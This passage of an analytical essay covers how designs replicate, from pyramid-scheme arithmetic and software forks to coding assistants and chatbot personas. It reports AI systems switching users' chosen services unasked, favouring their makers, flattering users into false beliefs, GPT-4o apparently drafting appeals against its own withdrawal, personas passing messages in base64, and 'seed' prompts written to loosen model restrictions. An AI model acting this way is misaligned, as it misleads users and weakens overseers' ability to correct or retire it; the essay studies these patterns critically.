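Even so, companies began to sell printers based on the design, and its descendants came to dominate the market for cheap 3D printers. RepRapPro, the project's own commercial arm in Britain, closed in January 2016 because that market had become so crowded. Prusa Research, a Czech company that grew out of the project, still prints plastic parts for new printers on hundreds of existing ones. Many of its competitors mould their parts in factories instead, so the design still spreads, but their printers no longer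 help to make the next ones.

### Why most people in a pyramid scheme lose

Money chain letters pay people who copy them with money from those who copy them later. The dime letters of 1935 typically listed six names. The reader sent a dime to the person at the top, crossed out that name, added their own at the bottom, and sent the new list to five friends. If everyone complied, the reader's name would be on 5 letters, then 25, and would eventually reach the top of 5⁶ = 15,625 letters, bringing in $1,562.50 in dimes.

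But every dime one person receives is a dime another person paid, so participants can't receive more than one dime each on average, leaving aside the names on the very first letter. They also have to pay for five stamps. For each person who gets 15,625 dimes, about 15,624 others get nothing, because they are in the last six rounds and their names never reach the top.

Modern pyramid schemes usually pay participants for each person they recruit directly. Suppose joining costs $300, of which $100 goes to the recruiter and $200 to the organiser. A participant needs three recruits to get their money back. Everyone except the first person was recruited by exactly one other participant, so 1,000 participants have 999 recruits in total. At most 333 people can have three or more recruits, so at least 667 lose money. Together, the participants pay in $300,000 and get back $99,900.

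If each participant in a recruitment scheme needs k recruits to break even, fewer than one in k can have done so at any given time, even if the scheme never runs out of people. Rapid growth doesn't help, because a large share of the participants will have only just joined. If everyone recruits three people, about two-thirds of all participants are always in the newest round.

Referral rewards can look like pyramid schemes. Jurvetson and Draper imagined a software company that would pay a customer 1% of the price when a friend bought a copy, 0.5% when a friend's friend did, 0.25% at the next level, and so on. They jokingly called it "the ultimate pyramid scheme", but the commissions on any sale could never exceed 2%. The last customer would also have software worth using, whereas the last person to join a pyramid scheme has only the right to recruit others. Some schemes blur this difference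 by selling an overpriced product along with that right.

A false promise can still keep people copying for a while, because they decide whether to join before they know what they will receive. Suppose each round of the dime letter takes a week, and each participant persuades two of their five friends, so R is 2. Each name takes six weeks to reach the top, and by then 64 times as many people are joining each week. The early participants then receive about 64 dimes each, or $6.40. That is far less than the letter promised, but it is an excellent return on a dime and five three-cent stamps, and they can truthfully tell their friends that the letter works.

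Even someone who understands the arithmetic might join if they think they are early enough. In schemes that pay for direct recruits, people who have paid but not yet recruited anyone have a strong reason to keep trying, since recruiting is the only way to get their money back. Eventually most of the people they ask have already joined or know someone who lost money, and R falls below 1. If the number of participants in the dime letter has doubled every week until then, over 98% of them joined in the last six weeks, too late to be paid.

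## What leads developers to fork code and deploy more AI models?

Dropbox rewarded its users for referrals, but developers need no such reward to copy open-source code, because a copy already saves them the work of writing the program. Their copies are hard to count, partly because "fork" can mean either a separately developed copy or any copy made with the "Fork" button on GitHub, a website where many open-source projects keep their code.

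In *How Has Forking Changed in the Last 20 Years?*, Zhou, Vasilescu and Kästner distinguish hard forks, which are independent copies, from social forks, which people make to contribute to the original project. Developers have often disapproved of hard forks, which can split a community, but GitHub encourages social forks because contributors usually edit a copy and then offer their changes to the original.

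Suppose 1,000 people press GitHub's fork button for an invoicing program. Of these, 900 never change anything, 95 fix a bug and send the fix back, and five develop their own versions. Meanwhile, 20,000 shops run copies downloaded from the project's website. Nobody could tell from the fork count how many separate versions are being maintained or how many shops run the program. The count can also miss copies of the code, because someone can download a project and upload it as a new one without pressing the button. *Forking Without Clicking* (2020) looks at how to identify such unrecorded forks, for example by searching for projects that share part of their change history.

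### Why developers fork

Developers often fork a project because it does nearly everything they want but doesn't support the platform they want to use. *Blockchain-Oriented Software Variant Forks* (2022) examined 86 variants of ten popular projects and found that 56 (65%) existed to support a different blockchain platform. Earlier research that it summarises found that Android app developers had other motives, such as rebranding, small customisations and extra features.

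Few forks become popular. *Why Modern Open Source Projects Fail* (2017) looked at the fork of each failed project with the most stars, which are public bookmarks on GitHub. Most of these forks had hardly any stars, and developers rarely used a fork to continue a failed project. One exception was Google's fork of a tool for Android developers, which had 6,178 stars. Stars are only indirect evidence of activity, because a fork without any may still be actively maintained.

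Forks that survive tend to develop separately from the original project. The blockchain study cites research on 10,979 pairs of an original project and a variant, of which only about 11% had exchanged any code. A fork that takes no code from the original also misses its security fixes, so a dangerous flaw repaired in the original may remain in every descendant.

### Why "viral" is the wrong word for a licence

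Some open-source licences have a *copyleft* condition. Anyone may copy and change the program, but whoever distributes a changed version must offer its source code under the same licence. The best-known example is the GNU General Public License. Critics have called such licences "viral" because the terms pass from each copy to the next.

A copyleft licence's terms pass to each copy of a program, but they don't cause the copying. If nobody wants an invoicing program, a copyleft licence won't bring it users. A chain letter contains a request to copy it, while a copyleft licence only sets conditions for people who have already decided to distribute a copy. The licence can still affect the reproduction number by changing how many people want to copy the program. Some companies avoid copyleft code because they don't want to publish their own changes. Some volunteers prefer it because nobody can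 turn their work into a closed product, so the overall effect could be an increase or a decrease.

Nor does a licence guarantee that its own terms will survive copying, as AI models show particularly clearly.

### Family trees of AI models

A company that releases an *open-weight* model publishes its weights, the numbers that training has set, so that other people can download the model, run it and change it. Developers share such models on a website called Hugging Face. They make new models from old ones in four main ways:

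- *Fine-tuning* trains the model further on new examples.
- An *adapter* is a small add-on that changes the model's behaviour.
- *Quantisation* stores the weights less precisely, so that the model fits on cheaper computers.
- *Merging* combines several models into one.

*Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025) covers 1.86 million models on Hugging Face. A model's page can carry a tag that identifies its parent and how the developer adapted it, and the paper uses these tags to build family trees. The tree for one IBM model, Granite 3.1, contained 147 models over five generations. IBM's original had 18 children, 13 quantised and five fine-tuned. Only two of the 18, both fine-tuned, had children of their own. In most other trees, too, models tended to descend directly from one popular model rather than through a long chain of copying, although some lines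 ran to nearly 40 generations.

To see which traits persist, Laufer and colleagues compared parents and children. The *mutation rate* for one parent and child is

1 − (traits they share ÷ traits that either of them has).

If a parent supports English, French and German and its child supports French, German and Spanish, they differ on two of four languages, so the rate of change is one half. Each model has only one licence, so the average rate of 15% for licences means that 85% of children kept their parent's licence. For the main task, such as translation or generating text, the rate was 23%.

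The changes mostly went in the same directions. Child models tended to list fewer languages than their parents, and English usually remained. Developers tended to move away from the licences that companies such as Google and Meta write for their own models. For example, the licence for Google's Gemma models restricts some uses and requires anyone who passes on a derivative to include the agreement. When a child of a Gemma model had a different licence, it was most often Apache 2.0 or MIT, which contain no such restrictions. A new label doesn't cancel the original terms, so some of these developers may have breached them.

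Laufer and colleagues also report a drift towards copyleft licences, but the evidence for this is much weaker than for the drift away from company licences. They arranged the 20 most common licences in the order that best fits the direction of the changes, and count four of the last eight as copyleft. But one of those four, CC BY 4.0, only requires users to credit the author.

Another comparison suggests that developers often change models in similar ways. Laufer and colleagues compared models' descriptions and found that siblings, which are models derived from the same parent, resembled each other more than they resembled their parent. Random changes would produce the opposite pattern. If each child changed a random 10% of its parent's traits, it would differ from its parent in 10% of them and from a sibling in about 19%.

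The drift toward English and permissive licences may reflect developers' preferences, but the data consist of labels, not tests of the models. A model that lists only English may still write good French. A program that fills in "English" and "Apache 2.0" by default would also create the same drift without anybody choosing it. Software clearly writes some of the descriptions, since about 30% of derived models have one that mentions automatic generation. The trees also omit parents that nobody recorded.

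Documentation also shrank, and a parent model's description was on average about twice as long as its child's. Someone who downloads a grandchild of a well-documented model may therefore never see the original's warnings. A safety check that relies on such warnings or on licence restrictions needs to allow for them disappearing after one or two rounds of copying.

For downloads, by contrast, *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025) found that models with fully open licences were losing share to models whose licences include rules on acceptable use. This can be true even if developers often drop such rules from derivatives, because a few popular originals can receive far more downloads than thousands of derivatives. The study also found that fine-tuned models accounted for 21% of downloads, and quantised ones for 4%.

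### Letting the assistant choose

When a developer asks an AI coding assistant to "add a database", the assistant may choose the product and install it without the developer ever making a choice. Ong and Vikati (2026), in *What Claude Code Actually Chooses*, gave Anthropic's coding assistant 2,430 requests that named no product. When it made a clear choice, it often picked the same product for most requests of a given type, such as GitHub Actions for 94% of requests about automatic building and testing, and Stripe for 91% of requests about payments. It never picked Redux, a well-known tool for web applications, as its main choice. In 12% of clear choices, it wrote its own code instead of using an existing product, so assistants can also reduce the copying of existing designs.

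Assistants sometimes replace a service that the user has already chosen. *The Invisible Hand* (Zhang, Zhai and colleagues, 2025) tested seven models by asking them to debug, translate or extend code that already used a particular service. In 2% of about 571,000 responses, the model switched to another provider without being asked. In a test with human participants, 87% did not notice the switch. When the models wrote code from scratch, they mostly favoured Google and Amazon. Microsoft had 23% of the cloud market but appeared in only 2% of the code for cloud hosting, so the models weren't just reproducing market shares.

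These results don't show whether models favour their own makers, because any model might choose Google for speech recognition. *Do LLMs Favor Their Providers?* (Catal, Wolf and colleagues, 2026) addresses this by comparing ten models from companies that sell online services with three from companies whose services were not part of the test. The test covered 20 kinds of task, such as storing files or transcribing speech, and several companies offered a suitable service for each. For example, Gemini 2.5 Flash used a Google service in 47.0% of its answers, while the three comparison models did so in 28.2% of theirs. The difference of 18.8 percentage points estimates how much Gemini 2.5 Flash favours Google.

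Catal and colleagues tested seven of the ten models both on single answers and on projects of ten files:

| Model | Maker | Single answers | Whole projects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Google | +18.8 | +39.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Google | −4.5 | +16.3 |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | OpenAI | +7.9 | +18.2 |
| GPT-5.4 | OpenAI | +0.5 | +6.9 |
| Nova Pro | Amazon | +12.2 | +30.8 |
| Granite 4.0 H Small | IBM | +2.9 | +2.4 |
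| Qwen 3.6 Plus | Alibaba | 0.0 | +3.3 |

All seven models favoured their makers' services in whole projects (Microsoft's services counted as OpenAI's own), but the results for single answers were mixed. Another Amazon model, Nova-2 Lite, chose Amazon's services 13.8 points less often than the comparison models did.

When Gemini 2.5 Flash chose Google for the first file of a project, it also chose Google 90% of the time in later files with unrelated tasks. Catal and colleagues suggest that an early choice can lock in later ones. But a model that usually picks Google would produce a similar figure even if the first file had no influence on the rest. Comparing these projects with ones where the same model chose Amazon first would help separate the two explanations.

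Small changes to the request also had a large effect. When four of the models worked on whole projects and the request listed possible services, they chose their own maker's service 67% of the time if it was listed first and 30% if it was listed last. That gap is nearly as large as the strongest preference in the table.

### Choosing which AI to build into a program

Nine of the 20 tasks in that study, such as file storage and sign-in, involved no AI service. Free Systems' *The Quiet Bundling* directly studied how coding assistants choose AI models. It gave Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex 25 programs that didn't yet use any AI provider, each missing a function that needed a language model or a similar AI service. When free to choose, Claude Code used Anthropic's software more than 80% of the time, and Codex used OpenAI's almost every time.

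The researchers then described the rival's software as faster and better documented, using invented figures. Codex mostly switched to Anthropic, while Claude Code stayed with Anthropic in 88% of runs. Without the Claude Code program around it, the same Claude model chose Anthropic only 22% of the time when free to choose, and 16% when told that OpenAI's software was better. Most of Claude Code's preference therefore came from the instructions and tools that Anthropic had put around the model. Free Systems suspects a built-in guide to Anthropic's software, which the model mentioned in its reasoning, but the experiment can't confirm this because it removed everything around the model at once.

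A model's idea of who it is may also contribute. In *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* (2025), researchers told models they were either ChatGPT or Gemini and asked them to rate job candidates and software. In 20 of 24 tests, the models rated whichever option matched their assigned identity higher. This would help explain why a program that introduces its model as Claude gets more recommendations for Claude.

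Models also favour their own makers' AI assistants when giving ordinary advice. *How Language Models Learn Taste* (Parikh, 2026) asked 102 models to recommend an AI assistant. Anthropic's models named Claude in 92% of their answers, and other companies' models named it in 15%. But models don't favour everything their makers sell. Google's models recommended Google's search engine and browser less often than other companies' models did.

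### From a preference to a loop

Suppose Claude Code builds a program that uses Claude to sort a shop's email. This adds a deployment of Claude, but one that only sorts email and will probably never recommend an AI model to anyone. A closed loop requires new deployments that themselves lead to more deployments.

Whether coding assistants keep spreading this way depends on how many of the programs they write are themselves coding assistants. Suppose each installation writes ten programs that use AI, and eight of them use its maker's model. If 1% of those that use the maker's model are coding assistants, each installation leads to an average of 0.08 new ones, and the chain soon ends. If 20% are, the average is 1.6, and the number of installations can grow. We would also have to subtract the assistants that people would have installed anyway. None of the experiments above followed a deployment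 to see what it recommended next.

These studies also mostly measured which AI an assistant chooses, not whether it adds AI where none is needed. In the Free Systems experiment, the missing functions already called for AI. Ong and Vikati's survey left the choice of product open but had no category for AI models. A better test would use tasks that an ordinary program can do well, such as sorting invoices by date, and count how often the assistant adds a language model anyway. If assistants only shift developers from one AI company to another, they change market shares without increasing the number of AI deployments.

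Training could also create a feedback loop. If deployed models write much of the text that later models learn from, the designs they use most often may become more common in that text. *The Matthew Effect of AI Programming Assistants* (2025) found that assistants write working code more often in popular programming languages than in niche ones. That gives developers a reason to choose a popular language, which would provide more examples for the next model to learn from. The study measured the difference in success rates, but not whether it grows from one generation of models to the next.

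Parikh found some evidence that one model's preferences can pass to another. In one stage of training Tulu 3, an open model, GPT-4o rated possible answers and Tulu learned to prefer the higher-rated ones. Where the two models had favoured different brands, this stage moved Tulu's choices towards GPT-4o's by 8 percentage points, although the training examples contained almost no brand comparisons. The estimate is imprecise (the 90% interval runs from 2 to 14 points), and Parikh had to use a newer version of GPT-4o than the one that rated the answers. A research team also chose GPT-4o as the judge, so this doesn't show deployments multiplying by themselves.

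### How OpenClaw spread

OpenClaw is an open-source AI agent, a program that uses an AI model to carry out tasks such as answering email and managing a calendar. It has no model of its own, so users connect it to Claude, GPT, DeepSeek or another model. According to Binns (2026), Peter Steinberger built it as a weekend project and released it in November 2025. Each user installs a copy on their own machine, so each new user normally adds another running installation.

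Few people noticed the program for two months. *Agents Unleashed* reports that it took off in late January, after a post on Hacker News, a popular forum for programmers. According to *From Agent-Only Social Networks to Autonomous Scientific Research* (2026), the program was renamed from Clawdbot to Moltbot on 27 January, after Anthropic raised trademark concerns, and then to OpenClaw on 30 January. *ASTELD* (2026) dates the sharp rise in GitHub stars to 29 January. The program had been free to copy all along, so the timing probably had more to do with a jump in the number of people seeing it than with any change in its design.

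*Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (2026) attributes OpenClaw's rapid adoption to convenience and low setup cost. Tutorials made copying it easier still, and ASTELD links a second surge, in March, to a wave of Chinese-language tutorials and experiments by companies. The second surge looks more like replication than the first. Someone who installs OpenClaw and then writes a guide helps the next person make a copy, while readers of the same forum post may all install it without influencing each other. Nobody seems to have traced how many users learned of OpenClaw from earlier users, so its reproduction number is unknown.

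Other companies saw a chance to sell OpenClaw to people who couldn't install it themselves. Willison (2026) describes a Super Bowl advertisement for AI.com, whose founder promised a secure version that needed no technical skills. Willison suspected there was no product yet, since visitors could only reserve a username. Other developers wrote similar agents in different programming languages, and *Defensible Design for OpenClaw* (2026) lists several of these agents. A rewrite can copy the design without copying any of its code, and GitHub would not count it as a fork.

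The available numbers for OpenClaw measure very different things. A news summary titled *OpenClaw* gives 247,000 stars and 47,700 forks on GitHub. Around the same time, in March 2026, *Governance by Design* (2026) estimated more than 2 million monthly users from visits to the GitHub page and downloads. If that is roughly right, there were about 40 users for every fork. Most people who run OpenClaw evidently have no reason to fork it, and many of those who do may never run the program.

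OpenClaw's users also share *skills*, which are mostly written instructions that tell the agent how to do a particular job. *After the Party* (Xiong and Zhang, 2026) found 33,399 skills in OpenClaw's public registry in March and 65,175 in June. The most popular tenth received 47% of all downloads. Agents of this kind can install skills themselves, so a download doesn't always mean a person decided to copy anything. Before approving a skill, a checker would need to consider what appeals to agents as well as to people.

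Interest in OpenClaw was fading by June. Developers made 7,124 changes to its main code that month, down from 16,832 in May. Of the skills still listed in June, people had created 26,229 in March but only about 15,000 in April. But in mid-July, 97.5% of the skills that Xiong and Zhang had found three weeks earlier were still in the registry, where any user or agent could install them.

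## Do AI systems get their users to make more of them?

When a coding assistant installs its own maker's AI model, the developer may never notice that there was a choice of models. In spring 2025, by contrast, some ChatGPT users knowingly began publishing texts meant to elicit characters like the one they were talking to.

Lopez (2025), in *The Rise of Parasitic AI*, described the pattern on LessWrong, an online forum about reasoning and AI. She set out to learn what chatbots were doing with users who had lost touch with reality, but found that most of the people involved weren't psychotic. Their chatbots shared a persona that claimed to be self-aware and kept returning to spirals, recursion and awakening. Lopez calls these *Spiral personas*, and considers one parasitic only if it both promotes more such personas and harms its user. She thinks most do harm their users, mainly by reinforcing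 false beliefs. In March 2026 she published a revised account, CivAI's *Parasitic AI*.

### From first contact to posting

Lopez read hundreds, perhaps thousands, of accounts, mostly on Reddit. She did this by hand to avoid the risk of an AI tool distorting the results. She found almost nothing that fitted the pattern before January 2025, a few cases after that, and then a sudden rise at the start of April.

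GPT-4o, the ChatGPT model behind the vast majority of cases, had been available since May 2024, so its release can't explain the timing of the rise. Lopez mainly suspects an OpenAI update on 27 March. Another update, on 10 April, let ChatGPT remember earlier conversations. Users say this helped their personas develop, but it came slightly too late to have started the rise.

Her typical case takes about four months, though the timing and order varied a lot. In April, someone whose Reddit account may have been inactive for years reports that their ChatGPT has "awakened". In May they introduce the persona on several subreddits, with a short preface by them and a long manifesto by the persona. They gradually stop posting about their old interests, and user and persona start signing posts together as a "dyad". In June the pair begin a project, such as a website or a campaign for AI rights. By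 July the persona writes nearly everything, and one user remarked, "We are being used as copy and paste bots." Two personas may hold a conversation on Reddit while their users copy the messages between them.

Lopez's impression is that the people most likely to be drawn in used psychedelics or a lot of cannabis, had a mental illness, neurodivergence or a brain injury, or were interested in mysticism. Sexual or romantic role-play with AI didn't seem to matter. She had no comparison group of similar people who used ChatGPT without encountering a Spiral persona, so these impressions still need to be tested.

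### Seeds, spores and very small subreddits

A *seed* is a short prompt that users share to call up a certain kind of persona. Most of the seeds Lopez found describe or evoke the character and try to loosen the model's usual restrictions. A reader pastes the seed into a chatbot, and if a persona appears, it may help write the next one. Lopez tried a few on ChatGPT 5, which these users considered less receptive than GPT-4o, and the seeds worked about half the time.

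A *spore* is a stored description of one persona, meant for restarting it elsewhere. Most spores are for private use, such as moving a persona from GPT-4o to Claude, but a few users spread theirs widely.

One commenter on Lopez's post described making something similar. During a months-long episode that they later recognised as close to mania, they had been pasting whole transcripts from one chatbot into another. To save space, they told the AI to condense itself into a short text, which they used to open new conversations. They reported that the text brought back the same persona in GPT-4o, Gemini, Grok, Claude and Kimi, but that models that reason at length before answering soon dropped the character. Here the idea of making a copy came from the user, who was also the only judge of whether it had worked.

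Users also set up subreddits, chat servers and websites where they share seeds and spores. Some publish manifestos, explicitly hoping that AI companies will train later models on them. In one exchange, two personas wrote to each other in base64, a standard encoding that hides text from casual readers but that anyone can decode. They planned three short posts a day on X, a daily comment on Reddit and two longer articles a week. Each recruit's first task was to paste a text into several AI systems and report what happened. This instruction to copy is as explicit as a chain letter's, though Lopez doesn't report that anybody followed it.

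Her original post called projects "a very consistent development", but the revised version puts them at about 30% of cases. With that figure we can make a rough estimate of what it would take for seeds to keep spreading. Suppose 30% of personas lead to a project, every project publishes a seed, and a seed works half the time. If each seed persuades T people to try it, then

R = 0.3 × T × 0.5 = 0.15 × T

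and R reaches 1 when T is about seven. Seven people isn't many, but Lopez's description of the communities suggests that most seeds didn't get that far. She says in a comment that the little subreddits had around ten subscribers, that usually only the creator posted, and that posts got one vote or none. Users were absorbed in their own AI and rarely wrote about anyone else's.

CivAI's version adds that the personas usually seemed to appear spontaneously, without a seed. The jump in April 2025 therefore looks more like the result of one change at OpenAI, which could have reached millions of users at once, than of personas spreading from user to user. But one case could also lead to another without a seed. Someone who had read about an awakened AI might ask their own chatbot whether it was awake too, and the resulting persona would look spontaneous to anyone who saw only the transcript.

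### What one observer could count

By September 2025 Lopez had recorded 115 cases. She guessed that there were between 2,000 and 10,000, or between one in 400,000 and one in 80,000 of ChatGPT's roughly 800 million users, but she wasn't at all confident of the estimate. Another commenter pointed out that most people write little or nothing online, so if the same is true of affected users, there could be more than a million. If the personas push people to post, a few thousand is more plausible. Perhaps 30% of the accounts were newly created, which fits the lower figure, but Lopez couldn't tell whether their owners had used Reddit before under other names.

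Relying on public posts also makes the share of cases that led to a project look too high. Suppose 1,000 people meet a Spiral persona, 900 keep it to themselves, and 30 of the other 100 start a public project. Someone who reads only Reddit would conclude that 30% of personas lead to projects, but the true figure is 3%. A seed would then need to persuade about 67 people to try it for R to reach 1.

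Lopez also decided which accounts belonged to the pattern, and she recognised them partly by their spirals and alchemical symbols. She would probably have left out a persona that encouraged copying but talked about football. Some of the similarity between her cases may therefore come from how she selected them, and nobody else seems to have sorted the same accounts independently.

About half of the accounts she was tracking had stopped posting Spiral material by March 2026. She links this to OpenAI's first withdrawal of GPT-4o on 7 August 2025. But the model was back within days, and people lose interest in most things they post about obsessively. To know how much the withdrawal contributed, we would need to know how many accounts stopped each month before August, or how many users of other models stopped at the same time.

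### The campaign to keep GPT-4o

OpenAI made GPT-5 the default in ChatGPT on 7 August and removed most users' access to GPT-4o. Within hours, thousands of people were posting protests, many with the hashtag #keep4o. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) recounts how OpenAI's chief executive acknowledged the complaints and brought the model back within days as a "legacy" option. OpenAI permanently removed it from ChatGPT in February 2026. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) reports that OpenAI also announced an end to access through its programming interface that month.

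If conversations with GPT-4o led people to campaign for it, then its existing instances helped bring about all the instances that ran during those extra six months. The design would have multiplied through people, whether or not anything in the model was directed at that result.

There is some evidence that GPT-4o took part in asking for its return. An OpenAI employee known online as roon wrote that many of the messages were "clearly written by 4o", and that this was starting to get "a bit hair raising". Lopez at first thought the model had found such a successful tactic by luck, but later she was less sure.

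People who use a chatbot to write letters will use it for a letter of protest, just as they would for a complaint to their landlord. OpenAI trained GPT-4o before announcing its withdrawal, so the news could reach the model only through users or a web search. OpenAI's logs would show whether the user or the model first suggested writing to the company. Researchers could also compare appeals GPT-4o writes for itself with appeals it writes for another model withdrawn at the same time. If the appeals for itself were consistently more passionate, that would suggest more than ordinary helpfulness.

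Users had their own reasons to campaign for GPT-4o. Lai collected 1,482 English posts with the hashtag from 6 to 14 August 2025. About 27% expressed attachment to GPT-4o as a companion, and about 13% said the user depended on it for work or other practical tasks. Since 6% did both, about a third of the posts gave at least one of these reasons. The posts came from only 381 accounts, so a few prolific campaigners could strongly affect the percentages. People might also express stronger feelings in public than they have in private.

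Paying customers objected to losing a choice they thought they had bought. Lai argues that the forced change turned private grievances into a campaign about users' rights, citing as evidence that posts complaining of coercion used the language of rights more often. This is plausible, but both measures come from the wording of the same posts, and someone who writes "you took away my choice" is likely to mention rights too. Lai therefore treats the result as an association.

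*The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (2026), a larger study, found a similar mixture when it sorted roughly 57,000 posts from the movement by theme. About 30% concerned people's experiences with GPT-4o or their trust in OpenAI, 11% the campaign, and 10% user rights and AI governance. *The GPT-4o Shock* (2025), which compared reactions in Japanese and English, quotes people in both languages who felt they had lost a companion, and others who thought the new model reasoned badly.

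Users attached to AI characters had tried to save them before anyone talked about Spiral personas. Lai cites a study by Banks of Soulmate, a companion app that shut down. Some users tried to "reincarnate" their companions on another service, especially if they thought of a companion as portable. This was effectively the same as making spores, and the users' grief was enough to explain it.

On this evidence, GPT-4o's way of talking helped users become attached to it, and their attachment drove much of the campaign. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* mentions a researcher who regards such attachment as a safety concern in itself, because it can lead users to oppose a model's removal. That concern applies even if the model planned nothing, since a company may find it just as hard to withdraw a model that people love for ordinary reasons.

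### Why the personas resemble each other

People with very different interests ended up posting about the same spirals and flames. Lopez considers this some of the strongest evidence that the personas had aims of their own. But models with similar training might produce similar characters even without any contact between users.

Conversations between AI models can settle into the same behaviour whatever the starting topic. Ko and Geiping (2026), in *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations*, call such a stable set of behaviours an *attractor state*. Anthropic had already found one in Claude Opus 4, whose conversations with itself tended to drift towards mysticism and consciousness, sometimes with rows of spiral emojis. One commenter on Lopez's post argued that Anthropic was unlikely to have trained the related Claude Sonnet 4 on anything written after January 2025. If so, the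 model couldn't have learned the habit from the posts that began in April. Some users were also upset to find "their" insights in strangers' posts and assumed that someone had stolen them, as we would expect if many people had reached the same ideas separately.

Training could have created the shared tendency by rewarding answers that users liked. A commenter on a later post about these personas argued that vaguely spiritual talk holds some people's attention extremely well, so a model trained for approval would learn to produce it whenever a conversation turned toward spiritual topics. This could happen without any persona planning it or even lasting beyond one conversation.

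Seeds could still matter if the tendency is shared, because they might trigger it. Another commenter compared seeds to prions, misfolded proteins that make other proteins misfold. A prion passes on very little information because the other protein could already fold that way. The lit cell that spreads across a grid is similar, since the grid's rule determines nearly all of how it spreads.

One small experiment supports this comparison. A commenter gave Qwen3 and o3 text from a program that strings together New Age phrases, and both replied with even more mystical text. Scrambled passages from two occult books did not have this effect on any model the commenter tried, but a model's analysis of a scrambled passage did when pasted into a new conversation. Fairly coherent spiritual language may therefore be enough to produce the effect, whoever or whatever wrote it. Lopez's finding that seeds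 worked about half the time would be more informative if she had also tried mystical texts not designed as seeds.

Selection requires more than a trigger, because differences between seeds also have to survive copying, as new phrases did in chain letters. An archive of seeds like VanArsdale's archive of chain letters would show whether they do, but nobody seems to have built one. If selection has shaped seeds, later ones should work on more models or persuade more people to try them, and the phrases that make them more effective should reappear in the seeds derived from them. If instead each persona writes whatever its model tends to write, a new seed should resemble other seeds from the same model more than it resembles its parent seed.

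Many of the personas use the word "ache" for their lack of memory between conversations. Lopez took this seriously as a possible sign of experience because she knew of no human story about AI that used the word this way. In *On Lopez's "The Rise of Parasitic AI"*, the pseudonymous blogger Nyx (2026) replies that the models share most of their training text, and that any model trained after April 2025 may have learned from posts about the ache. Nyx suggests two ways to find out whether the personas' vocabulary spread by copying. Researchers could ask models from before the boom, in neutral language, about the end of a conversation. They could also train two models that differ only in whether their training text includes the Spiral posts.

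If the older models also said "ache", then the word can appear without spreading from person to person, though it could still have spread that way in 2025. A commenter who had collected strange outputs from earlier models recognised the recursion, the voids and the talk of self-awareness, but had never seen "the ache". This hints that some of the vocabulary is old and some new.

### Could a persona pursue its own spread?

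A persona might encourage copying because it has learned that the user enjoys being asked, or because it is pursuing more copies of itself. Both explanations predict the same behavior while the user is enthusiastic, but not once the user says that posting on Reddit is embarrassing and they would like to stop. A persona that aims to please should then drop the subject, while one that pursues its own spread should suggest something less embarrassing, such as saving the conversation in a file or writing privately to a friend. Researchers could test this with many simulated users by checking whether the suggestions change but still lead to new copies.

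Asking the persona about its motives wouldn't settle the matter. CivAI quotes a user who believed for six months that ChatGPT might be conscious, until Claude Sonnet 4.5 challenged ChatGPT's claims. When the user confronted ChatGPT, it answered that it had been trying to please. Lopez points out that this answer was probably an attempt to please too.

*Persona self-replication experiment* (2026) tested whether a persona could direct its own copying if it had much better tools. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o on 224 conversations to make it receptive to an "awakened" persona from Reddit. The persona and Claude Sonnet 4.5 then discussed what a successor should keep. The two models wrote 50 new conversations from the resulting specifications, and the researchers fine-tuned a fresh copy of GPT-4o on those.

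To measure the result, the researchers showed each model seven descriptions of what it might be and had it rate them from −2 to 2, without giving it the persona's prompt. Each model's score was its rating of the awakened description minus its average rating of the other six. Ordinary GPT-4o scored −1.08, the version the researchers had trained scored 0.88, and the version trained to the persona's own specifications scored 1.38. The same 50 conversations raised the score of Llama 3.3, an open-weight model from Meta, only from 0.25 to 0.42.

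In another test, the original persona read pairs of answers to 50 questions and tried to pick its own. When the other answers came from its successor, it was right 29 times, about what it would get by guessing. When they came from ordinary GPT-4o with the persona's prompt but no special training, it was right only 11 times and usually picked GPT-4o's answers instead. Prompting alone is therefore enough to pass this test, so the rating test is better evidence that training made the model prefer the persona even without the prompt.

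The researchers supplied the training tools and the helper, and they decided to start the process. This shows that a persona could reproduce with help, but not that it would seek that help out. The post also reports that users generally don't get the same character back when they paste prompts or conversations into a different model. This is compatible with Lopez's finding that Spiral behaviour transfers to most major models, because someone can easily get another talkative, mystical persona from Claude without getting the one they knew from GPT-4o.

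Lopez thinks several explanations may be true at once. Her best guess in 2025 was that the personas were mostly parasitic by accident and typically not malicious. A shared tendency, with seeds as an occasional trigger, best explains the rapid rise in April and the tiny audiences for most seeds. The evidence for selection is weaker. The evidence that personas pursue their own spread is weaker still, because everything Lopez observed in public would look much the same if they didn't.

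### Do the users' beliefs matter?

The longest dispute in the comments on Lopez's post was about the users. A commenter called nostalgebraist objected that she had described the texts closely but had barely mentioned what users believed about them. If someone believes that an AI is conscious, in danger and asking for help, then posting its manifesto is an ordinary act of kindness, though perhaps a mistaken one, and calling that person a host does nothing to explain it. Nostalgebraist compared her post to an account of Christianity as an infectious kind of text that makes its hosts put up large buildings, with no mention of what Christians believe.

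Another commenter welcomed an analysis that left the beliefs out, since claims of consciousness can spread equally well whether true or false. Nostalgebraist agreed that the truth of the claims didn't matter, but replied that the spread consists of people's choices. Without knowing which features of a text affect those choices, nobody can predict how far it will spread.

Lopez answered that she hadn't wanted to psychoanalyse strangers or draw hostile attention to them. She thought most of the users took the Spiral ideas at least somewhat seriously and felt hopeful and energised by them. She thought many acted out of altruism or curiosity, but also out of an inflated sense of importance that the AI had planted and encouraged. Other commenters suspected that the sense of importance often came first. Lopez also argued that good motives don't make the relationship harmless, since an ant infected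 with a parasitic fungus might feel wonderful and want to share the feeling.

Lopez is right about harm, since a generous person can still be badly hurt. On prediction, nostalgebraist has the better argument. The Facebook studies measured adoption probability without asking people what they believed, but such a measurement is reliable only while people's reasons stay the same. Suppose half of a seed's readers copy it to rescue a suffering being, and the other half copy it because the persona has told them they are specially chosen. A notice that the seed gives everyone the same flattering message might stop many in the second group, while the rescuers would carry on. An offer to store the persona safely might satisfy the rescuers but do nothing for those who feel chosen. Someone who knew only the overall copying rate could not predict either result.

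### Predictions for late 2026

Raymond Douglas's *Persona Parasitology* (February 2026) examined whether the comparison with parasites could predict anything. It argues that the replicator is an underlying pattern of information, and that the persona is more like a symptom. A kind and sincere persona can therefore belong to a pattern that spreads aggressively and harms people.

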